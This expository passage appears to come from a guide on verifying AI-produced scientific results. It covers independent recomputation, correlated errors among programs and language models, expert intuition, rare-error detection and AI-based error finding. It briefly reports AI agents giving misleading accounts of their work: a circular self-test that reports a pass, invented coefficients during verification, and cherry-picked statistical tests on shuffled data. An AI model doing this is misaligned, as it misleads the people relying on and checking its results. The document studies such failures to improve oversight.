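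In Zhou's pipeline, automatic checks stopped 18 of 65 planted defects, and an AI model that reviewed the code stopped 46 of the other 47. The model also rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect, mostly for tests it judged inadequate, but many of those objections pointed to real weaknesses.

Other errors are easier to find by checking the output than by reading the code. The reference tests led the agent to most of the bugs in CLAX-PT, and Nguyen noticed the wrong magnitudes by looking at numbers. A long simulation may become unstable only after thousands of steps, even if each line of code looks reasonable. Duplicated rows are easier to count with a program than to spot by eye. When Dong gave the model data tables to read, it noticed none of the 20 that contained duplicates.

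Correct code can also produce wrong results from unsuitable data. In the student projects that Lee and colleagues studied, human reviewers noticed share prices unadjusted for stock splits. When a company splits each share into two, the price halves but investors lose nothing. A program that calculates daily returns from the unadjusted prices will report a 50% loss. The sudden drop is obvious on a plot of the prices.

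## Recomputing the result by an independent route

A checker with enough time can recompute the result by a second route and compare the two answers. The comparison is less informative if the same mistakes could occur in both routes.

### How much the routes share

Suppose an AI system analyses a hospital's records and reports that a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 millimetres of mercury. The table lists four ways to obtain that figure again, starting with the one that shares the most with the original analysis.

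| Second route | Example | What it can newly expose | What it may repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code, run again | Rerun the script on the original files | A number that someone typed in or that depends on random choices | Every error in the code, method and data |
| New code, same method | Write the script afresh from a description | A join that duplicated patients | A comparison between groups that were never alike |
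| Different method | Compare each patient before and after starting the drug | Differences between the patients who took the drug and those who didn't | Readings that the hospital recorded wrongly |
| Different data | Use another hospital's records | Recording errors at the first hospital | Errors in the code and method, if the checker reuses them |

New data provide the most independent route only if the rest of the analysis changes too. Running the old code on another hospital's records repeats any bug in that code.

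Asking the same model again belongs in the first row. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older model, answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Checking a result by a different method can help more than repeating the same one. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing among 50 solutions that models wrote for each problem. Checking the steps with SymPy, an algebra program, worked better than taking a majority vote or asking the model to judge its own solutions.

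### What agreement is worth

Take two routes that are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. If two wrong answers match one time in twenty, the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is

0.0005 / (0.81 + 0.0005) ≈ 0.06%.

Now suppose that the second route repeats half of the first route's errors identically, but is still wrong only 10% of the time overall. The routes then agree on a wrong answer about 5% of the time and on the right one about 85% of the time, so the chance of error after agreement is

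0.05 / (0.85 + 0.05) ≈ 5.6%.

That is about 90 times higher. The second pair also agrees more often, on 90% of results compared with 81%, so frequent agreement doesn't show that two routes are independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for the overlap. If the routes have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

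chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the first route is wrong 10% of the time and the second 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent. That can rise to 5% if the first route is wrong whenever the second is.

### Programs written separately

Engineers have tried to make critical software safer by having several teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared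 the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, while independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

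About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred at both universities. For instance, some students tested whether three points lie on a line by calculating an angle between them. For points on a line, the angle can be 0° or 180°, but these students allowed for only one of these values. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

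Supporters of the voting approach criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by different AI agents and models in three programming languages, and found the same pattern. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

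Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input on average.

### The electron's magnetic moment

Two routes can also disagree when neither contains an obvious mistake. The electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and physicists calculate its strength by adding a series of ever smaller corrections. The tenth-order correction comes from 12,672 Feynman diagrams, each of which stands for an integral. For about half of these diagrams, the physicist S. Volkov obtained a total of 6.824 ± 0.089, while a Japanese group's unpublished 2020 value was 7.604 ± 0.140. The uncertainties combine to

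√(0.089² + 0.140²) ≈ 0.166,

so the gap of 0.780 was about 4.7 standard deviations. An experiment could not have settled the matter. The gap changes the predicted magnetic moment by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, less than half the uncertainty of the best measurement.

Volkov calculated 3,213 integrals separately, while the Japanese group used a mathematical identity to combine the diagrams into 389 integrals. The two calculations also removed infinities from the integrals in different ways. Volkov later repeated his calculation with a third way of removing them and got 6.857, close to his first result.

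*Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Japanese group found the cause. The two methods divide the total differently, so the group couldn't compare the pieces directly. Instead, they calculated how much each piece should differ between the two methods. For the first piece, their value was −0.161 and Volkov's was 0.581, a difference of −0.7418 ± 0.0063. The expected difference was −0.7385, so the two calculations agreed. The group checked all 389 pieces this way and found none that was clearly wrong.

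But the small remaining differences were not random. In 98 pieces with a similar structure, the group's values tended to be higher than Volkov's. The average difference was about 0.010, with a typical uncertainty of 0.007, so a single piece would not have stood out. Random errors would have largely cancelled, leaving an uncertainty of 0.073 in the total for these pieces, but the actual differences added up to 0.994.

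The group's program estimates each integral by sampling it at billions of points. These 98 integrals had seemed relatively easy, so the group had not rerun them with as many points as some harder ones. When it did, using about 32 million processor-core hours, 85 of the 98 values fell. The new total, 6.800 ± 0.128, agreed with Volkov's. Both sides had used correct formulas, and the error came from the sampling. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025), a review of a closely related quantity, also reports the updated calculation.

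### When language models make the same mistake

Another language model can easily provide a second answer, but models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and for more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

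Multiple-choice questions make matching errors more likely because they offer few wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies answer several sets of questions. The four never agreed on a wrong answer to any of 60 competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They agreed on a wrong answer to 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions and 14% of a broader set, where most questions had ten options.

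Faulty answer keys can also exaggerate how often models make the same mistake. When the key is wrong, as Ansari and colleagues often found in physics benchmarks, models that give the correct answer appear to share an error.

A large panel of models adds less information than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about

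9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while independent votes would have made them right 99.99% of the time. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings.

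Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations predicted. However, the 5.2% was only 17 problems.

Agreement is still useful evidence. In *FORUM* (2026), three small models located objects in pictures from descriptions. Answers given by only one model were right 31% of the time, compared with 60% for answers given by two and 85% for answers given by all three. But a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

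Choosing a model from another company may help only a little. In one set of tests by Gorbett and colleagues, based on the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If two models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, that drop in correlation lowers the chance that an answer they agree on is wrong from 4.8% to 3.9%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second model that is wrong 5% of the time would lower that chance to 3.1%.

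Models may make some of the same errors because they learned from the same sources. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* found that strong models sometimes substitute a familiar textbook result for the one a physics question asks for. Two models may have learned the same textbook result. Shared training material might also help explain why three models from different companies sometimes missed the same terms in Schwartz's project.

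### Checks that share the mistake

The most common fault in the AI-written missile programs shows how self-verification can become circular. Each program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them.

The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a long, flat triangle. The circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a smaller circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) also contains them. If an agent tests its program by calculating the expected radius with the same formula the program uses, both calculations give 13 and the agent reports a pass. Testing a thousand more triangles this way would also produce only passes.

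A better test starts from the definition of the smallest circle. It tries many possible centres, measures the distance from each to the farthest point and keeps the shortest of these distances. For the flat triangle, this gives a radius of 5. Even a correct test would miss the mistake on an equilateral triangle, because the two circles are identical there.

To find out whether a check is circular, a reader can ask where the expected value came from. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier studies of separately written programs assumed an output was correct whenever two versions agreed. Those studies could not detect errors that both versions shared.

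### Running the analysis on shuffled data

Another way to test an AI system is to give it data for which the correct conclusion is known. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) by shuffling each column of a data set separately. In a table of people's heights and weights, shuffling keeps every value but pairs the heights with the weights at random. Any remaining relation between the columns is due to chance, so an agent that still finds strong evidence of one is responding to noise.

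They gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 real data sets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They also made five changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst:

- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing the column names with generic ones
- shuffling the column names but leaving the descriptions unchanged
- stating beforehand that the answer was probably yes
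- stating beforehand that it was probably no

They ran each version 20 times on the real data and 20 times on shuffled data, for a total of 200 runs per data set. The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check compares the spread of answers on the real and shuffled data. An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means they are indistinguishable. A data set passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

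Five data sets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, about schools, had an average answer of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28, so the agent's yes was not clearly different from its answers to noise. A data set about mortgages had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks because its overlap was only 0.10.

A single run could produce a yes for any of the 11 data sets. Most classifications became stable within five runs, but three borderline cases needed far more. When the agent found strong relations in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

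Asking an agent to judge a conclusion's stability was a poor substitute for the repeat runs. A supervising agent estimated how often a repeat run would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual frequencies was 0.34 for real data and 0.18 for shuffled data.

Variation between runs does not always come from an error by the agent. Twenty-nine human teams also analysed one of the data sets to answer whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. Seventy-six percent of the human analyses supported the claim that they do, compared with 86% of the agent's, and the human conclusions were more evenly spread.

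Passing both checks shows that the agent's yes depends on relations in the data, but not that the agent has interpreted them correctly. In the hospital example, doctors might have given the drug mainly to healthier patients. Shuffling would remove that pattern too, so an agent that wrongly credited the drug could pass both checks. A relation may also be too weak to matter. When Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the shuffled data with data containing a weak effect that explained 1% of the variation, two of the five data sets that had passed no longer did.

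### Choosing one second route

A checker who has time for only one second route should change the part of the original route that is most likely to be wrong. If the method is standard but the code is long and complicated, the checker should write new code. If the result depends on a debatable choice of method, new code would only repeat that choice, so a different method is better. If the result depends entirely on one instrument, measuring with another is most useful.

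A rough route with its own errors can be a better check than an accurate one that shares the original's. Suppose the second route is wrong 30% of the time, but independently of the first, and wrong answers again match one time in twenty. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong is then

0.0015 / (0.63 + 0.0015) ≈ 0.24%,

compared with 5.6% for the more accurate route that repeats half of the first one's errors. The drawback is that the rough route disagrees with the first on 37% of results, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases the first route was right.

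Whoever does the second calculation should not see the first answer and should decide beforehand how closely the two answers must agree. If an AI system does the second calculation, the checker can start a new session and give it the question and the data but not the earlier working.

### When the routes disagree

Two routes that disagree can't both be right unless they compute different things. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the first is wrong in about half of the disagreements, so there is no reason to trust a result because it came first. Averaging the results doesn't help either. The average of the two early values for the electron would have been 7.214, about 0.4 higher than both final values.

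The checker has to find the cause:

1. Confirm that both routes use the same definitions, units and data, and that the gap is larger than their uncertainties can explain.
2. Compare a value from halfway through. If the routes agree there, the cause is probably in the second half. Repeating this can locate the first mismatch among 64 steps in six comparisons.
3. If no step stands out, check whether many small differences lean the same way, as they did in the 98 integrals.
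4. Try both routes on a case with a known answer.
5. Correct the cause and recalculate, without adjusting anything just to close the gap.

The second step requires values that should be the same in both routes. If the methods divide the problem differently, researchers first have to work out how the intermediate values should be related, as Aoyama and colleagues did. If nobody can find the cause of a disagreement, the researchers should report both values and the gap between them.

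## When an expert's sense that something is wrong can be trusted

Readers fully recompute few results, and they often choose which ones because something looks wrong, even if they can't yet say what. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein worked out when such a feeling can be trusted. They had spent their careers on opposite sides of the question and expected to disagree.

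Gary Klein found that commanders of firefighting crews usually came up with only one plan, imagined carrying it out and changed it if they saw a problem. He had expected them to weigh two plans against each other. Other researchers in his tradition studied nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but interviewers took them through particular cases and found the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

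Early in his career, by contrast, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. The training school's figures showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain. In a 1954 review of about 20 studies, the psychologist Paul Meehl had similarly found that simple statistical formulas nearly always predicted better than clinicians did.

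### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition is a kind of recognition, in which a cue calls up something stored in memory. For that to work, two conditions have to hold:

1. The environment is regular enough that some cues really do go with some outcomes.
2. The person has had long practice there, with quick and clear feedback.

Stock-picking fails the first condition, because investors would already have bid up the price of a share if there were a reliable public sign that it was cheap. A commander at a skyscraper fire with unexpected structural damage fails the second, because such fires have regularities but the commander has had no chance to learn them.

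In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) had already suggested that researchers disagreed about experts because they studied different tasks. Those who found poor judgement had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, while those who found skill had looked at fields such as physics, where the material stays the same. He listed astronomers, physicists, mathematicians and livestock judges among the occupations with real expertise, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among those without it. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most expertise is patchy in this way.

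Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked". One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them, by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients. Checkers can create a milder version of this problem if they follow up only the results that look wrong. They will sometimes be proved right, but they won't learn about the bad results that looked fine.

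### Which scientists meet the conditions

Someone who uses one spectrometer every day has close to ideal conditions for learning to sense when a result is wrong. They see hundreds of spectra from the same machine, and they can do a blank run to check the same afternoon whether an odd peak was real. But the skill covers only the faults they have met. The astronomers at Parkes knew their telescope well and still needed several attempts before they thought of a microwave oven door as the source of a false signal.

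A theorist is also well placed to develop a reliable sense that something is wrong, because algebra is perfectly regular and substituting a solution back into its equation shows within minutes whether it is correct. This skill has limits too. Pandey and colleagues reported that most physicists' first answer to the problem about atoms in polarised light was wrong, and a theorist who must wait twenty years for an experiment to test a conjecture gets almost no feedback on it.

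Experts who read studies that are seldom replicated have the least reason to trust their sense that something is wrong. After a thousand papers, they know very well what a published paper looks like, but they have rarely been told which ones were true. There does seem to be something to learn, because forecasts of replication have some predictive power. But these readers don't meet the second condition, since they get too little feedback to learn it.

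### Keeping score

A good sense of error could develop under these conditions, but whether a particular person has one must be judged from their track record. A tester can measure it by giving the person a mix of results known to be right or wrong and asking them to mark each as suspicious or not. The numbers that matter are the share of wrong results they flag (hits) and the share of right results they flag (false alarms).

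Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, combines the two. Suppose each result causes some amount of unease, with bad results causing more on average, and that both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. For a reader who catches 70% of bad results and rejects 20% of good ones,

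d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.20) = 0.524 − (−0.842) ≈ 1.37,

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. If someone showed this reader one bad result and one good one, they would pick out the bad one about 83% of the time.

The hit rate alone says little, because a reader can raise it just by being more suspicious. These three readers are equally good at telling bad results from good:

| Reader | Bad results caught | Good results rejected | d′ |
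|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object | 39% | 5% | 1.37 |
| In between | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Quick to object | 90% | 47% | 1.37 |

A reliable score takes many cases. With 20 bad and 20 good results, a measured d′ of 1.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.2. With 100 of each, the range narrows to about 1.0 to 1.7.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to whether a judgment is right. People tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, so several weak pieces of evidence that all point the same way can make someone very confident. The exceptions tend to be in fields with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, often decline to judge matters outside their own area. The experts whom Sehwag and colleagues tested also had some idea of which experimental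 outcomes they could predict. But confidence can't replace a record of right and wrong answers, because it took such a record to show that these experts had any sense of when they would be right.

Judgement is also inconsistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because a formula always gives the same answer for the same test scores. A checker can test their own consistency by judging a few old results again after some weeks, without looking at their first verdicts.

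### Missing what nobody was looking for

A reader's good record at catching errors applies only to particular kinds of error. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a 2013 experiment by Drew and colleagues as perhaps the best known of its kind in radiology. Radiologists searched five sets of CT images for signs of lung disease, and most failed to notice a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had put into the scans. They were trained observers doing a familiar task, but they were looking for something else.

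A gorilla in a lung has no medical importance, and radiologists aren't trained to find one, but other studies in the review used unexpected findings that did matter, such as a large breast mass. According to the review, radiologists may also be less likely to notice other abnormalities after finding one. Someone who checks a derivation for sign errors and finds one could similarly miss an invented table. It probably helps to read once with a specific error in mind and once without, much as Yanai and Lercher's students found more when they had no hypothesis to test.

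### When errors become rare

People also miss more of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

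Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people miss rare targets because they answer too fast. They had 20 people look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people who couldn't correct themselves missed 31% of the tools, compared with 10% for those who could. Many had evidently seen the tool just after pressing the key for "no". Haste may not fully explain the misses, because in later work by Wolfe's group, the miss rate stayed fairly high even when people were penalised for answering too fast.

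Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would apply to radiologists, who take far longer over each image. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a working clinic. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12%. The false alarm rate rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be chance.

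The clinic figures happen to match the reader with a d′ of 1.37. The laboratory figures give about 1.79, so rarity may not have been the only cause of the extra misses. If the radiologists had only become more reluctant to object, and false alarms had fallen from 27% to 20% as a result, misses should have risen from 12% to about 17%. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, and with 50 cancers the estimates are rough.

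*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the main effect was that people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

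This matters for AI results because the better systems now make few errors on some kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 closed physics calculations right, so a person checking them would have had one error to find, the same rarity as in Fleck and Mitroff's hardest condition. The tendency to say "fine" doesn't depend on looking at pictures, although most of the evidence comes from people doing that, and reading a derivation is slower and more deliberate. If the reader with a d′ of 1.37 objects only when that makes them right most often, they will catch 37% of the errors when 20% of results are wrong, but only about 1.5% when 2% are wrong.

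Approving nearly everything isn't careless when nearly everything is correct, because it makes the reader right most often. It becomes a bad policy if missing an error does much more harm than a needless check. When 20% of results are wrong, catching 70% of the errors while wrongly flagging 20% of correct results is the best balance if a missed error is about three times as harmful as a false alarm. When 2% are wrong, a missed error has to be about forty times as harmful for that balance to be best. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes, a missed error would have to waste a little under seven hours, and plenty of errors in published work waste more than that.

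Readers can also miss one kind of error because it is rare, even when other kinds are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reader who often catches wrong coefficients may still miss a made-up reference value that turns up once a year.

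Feedback makes people more reluctant to identify rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies where participants learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start counting doubtful cases as targets. So the prompt feedback that builds a sense of error can also lead people to stop using that sense, unless the practice cases include enough errors.

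### Do hunches about people work on machines?

Most scientists learned to recognize mistakes from ones that people made. How much of that skill carries over to AI-produced results depends on the cues they were using.

Some cues, such as inconsistent notation and figures that didn't match the text, were useful because they suggested the author had been careless elsewhere too. Suppose that 60% of wrong manuscripts by people look sloppy and only 20% of sound ones do. If 20% of all manuscripts are wrong, a tidy one by a person has an 11% chance of being wrong. If a model's manuscripts look tidy whether they are right or wrong, a tidy one still has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a reader who relies on the old cue will be falsely reassured.

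AI models also make errors where a trained person would be unlikely to. Claude could carry out most of Schwartz's calculation but invented coefficients when asked to verify it. An experienced supervisor knows which steps students get wrong, reads those closely and skims the rest, but a model's errors may be in the steps the supervisor skims.

There is also a good case for trusting an expert's sense of error here, because much of what an expert knows applies no matter who produced the result. A formula with the wrong limit is wrong whoever wrote it, and Nguyen could ask what α = 0.27 stood for without a theory of how agents fail. Kahneman and Klein consider it a mark of real expertise to notice when a case fits no familiar pattern, and this ability should help with unfamiliar errors too.

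When experts move from checking human work to checking AI work, their knowledge of the subject probably remains useful, but their habits of where to look for errors probably serve them badly. Schwartz's experience with the factorization formula fits this, since he knew how to correct it but at first read past it. Researchers could test this by giving specialists a mix of human and machine errors without saying which is which, and comparing their d′ for the two.

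People may form new habits quickly if they find out how well they did. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed more hidden defects after seeing their earlier results. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and Shanteau found that expertise develops best where the subject matter is stable. Someone's feel for one model's weaknesses may be out of date by the time they develop it.

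### Acting on a hunch

When 20% of results are wrong, a warning from the reader with a d′ of 1.37 raises the chance of an error to 47%. When 2% are wrong, it raises it to only 7%. Neither is enough to reject a result, but both are enough to justify some work. The sensible response is to turn the hunch into a specific check:

1. Write the hunch down before investigating, so that it counts towards the record either way.
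2. Find the feature that caused it. The interviewers got further with the nurses by going through particular cases than by asking for general rules, and a checker can do the same by pointing to the line or the data point where the unease began.
3. Name an error that would produce that feature.
4. Choose a check that this error would fail and a correct result would pass.
5. Note the outcome, including when the hunch was wrong.

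The fourth step matters most. Suppose the hunch has raised the estimated chance of an error to 47%. If the result then passes a general check that exposes 60% of errors, the chance is still 26%, higher than before the hunch. If it instead passes a check that targets the suspected fault and would expose it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 4%, provided the hunch was about that fault.

When errors are rare, the absence of a hunch means little. Klein's premortem, a method for testing plans, can help a checker come up with suspicions. In a premortem, team members imagine that their project has already failed and take two minutes to write down why. A checker can similarly suppose that a result has just been retracted, then test the most likely reason.

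## Which checks to give to another AI

A reader who misses most rare errors could have another AI system search for them. Eighteen months ago, models missed most errors in published papers, but in some fields they now find most of them.

### How many errors models find

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a test made up of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Ten models had to list every error in each paper. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one, so each match came with about 15 other reports for someone to read and dismiss. The models also rarely found the same error again when they repeated the task.

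A year later, in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Paper Assistant Tool on the 29 SPOT errors that occur in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. Gemini found 16 in a single reading. The tool, which runs the same model many times, found 26 (89.7%). It divides a paper into parts, uses more computing time on the harder ones, and merges the reports after a web search for invented references. In a paper on Banach spaces, Gemini accepted a false claim in its single reading, while the tool constructed a counterexample that broke the main theorem.

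Part of the jump from 21.1% comes from the choice of errors and from a less literal grader. Even in 2025, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors when it had four attempts, but none of the duplicated figures.

The latest results in medicine are higher still. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) describes a study in which a team led by Ruslan Rust gave 15 models reports of clinical trials with known methodological flaws. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors, while human reviewers found about 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest. Two other Anthropic models graded the answers, which might have favoured it, although they had to follow a fixed answer key. The human figure is in line with earlier trials of peer review.

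AI systems can also write whole reviews. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than ones by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors who didn't know which reviews were which preferred the AI ones in most cases. Results from other comparisons are mixed. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

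### How many of the alarms are false

A checker that flags 99% of papers with serious errors is nearly useless if it also flags 90% of sound papers. If 20% of papers contain a serious error, a flagged paper has only a 22% chance of containing one.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open-weight models whether published articles contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article. The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal.

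Stronger tools raise fewer false alarms, but they still raise many. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes a program that uses patterns written by a language model to look for faults in scientific code. In a fresh sample of published code, 54% of its reports were valid. In an earlier sample, 62% were valid overall, but only 24% for the most serious faults, such as data leakage. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each report, finding one real error takes about 19 minutes at 54%, 42 minutes at 24%, and nearly three hours at o3's 2025 rate of 6.1%.

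Jayaram and colleagues' tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions to two computer science conferences before the deadline. They don't give a false alarm rate, but they surveyed authors, and 56% of respondents at one conference and 65% at the other said the tool's comments were mostly or entirely factual. More than 90% still found it helpful. Authors know their own paper well enough to dismiss a bad comment quickly, but an outside reader may not be able to.

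Which checks to give to another AI also depends on the subject. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen papers in familiar research areas. The AI reported mistakes in five papers, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five reports were right. This is encouraging, but even if only 55% of such reports were right, all five would be right about one time in 20.

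A much larger scan of astrophysics went badly. Casey Handmer used Claude Opus 5.5 to screen about 50,000 papers, mostly for signs such as plagiarism or chatbot text, and to examine 659 closely. He announced 872 major errors. For *In defense of astrophysics*, the computer scientist Durrett (2026) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few that concerned papers he knew. The first alleged error was a claim that simulations matched observations of galaxies. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The proposed correction relied heavily on one calibration that specialists generally avoid, and Torrey had co-written one of the papers that the scan cited against the claim. His sample is too small to show how many of the 872 errors are real, but assessing even those few took an expert.

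Headline figures from other scans need the same caution. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a scan of published AI papers. According to *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), a checker built on GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 objective errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. For NeurIPS papers, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The later papers may have been written less carefully, or they may just be longer. About 31% of the NeurIPS papers had an error that could affect how readers interpret the results, which is a more useful figure than 99.2%.

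The same source also reports an audit in which AI agents tried to reproduce papers from another conference, ICML. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. Failures often occurred only because a file was missing or a company had withdrawn a model, but some papers had clear discrepancies. One promoted training just 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the model released with it, 6.31% had been trained.

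### What a proof assistant guarantees

False alarms and missed errors are both much less of a worry when a proof assistant such as Lean has confirmed that a result follows from its definitions and assumptions. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) argue in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* that physicists should use such tools routinely. They disclose that Sarra works for a company that develops these tools and that Tooby-Smith started Physlib, a library of formal physics. Because of these interests, their account of the tools' limits is especially worth reading.

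Their example is a particle with a positive mass m and a velocity v, whose kinetic energy they define as ½mv². Lean accepts a short proof that this energy is never negative. If an AI system had mistakenly defined the energy as mv², Lean would accept the same proof, because mv² is never negative either. Lean checks the proof against the definition it is given, not whether that definition is correct physics.

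Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions:

1. Does the proof establish the formal statement?
2. Does the formal statement express the intended physics?
3. Do the assumptions suit the real system?

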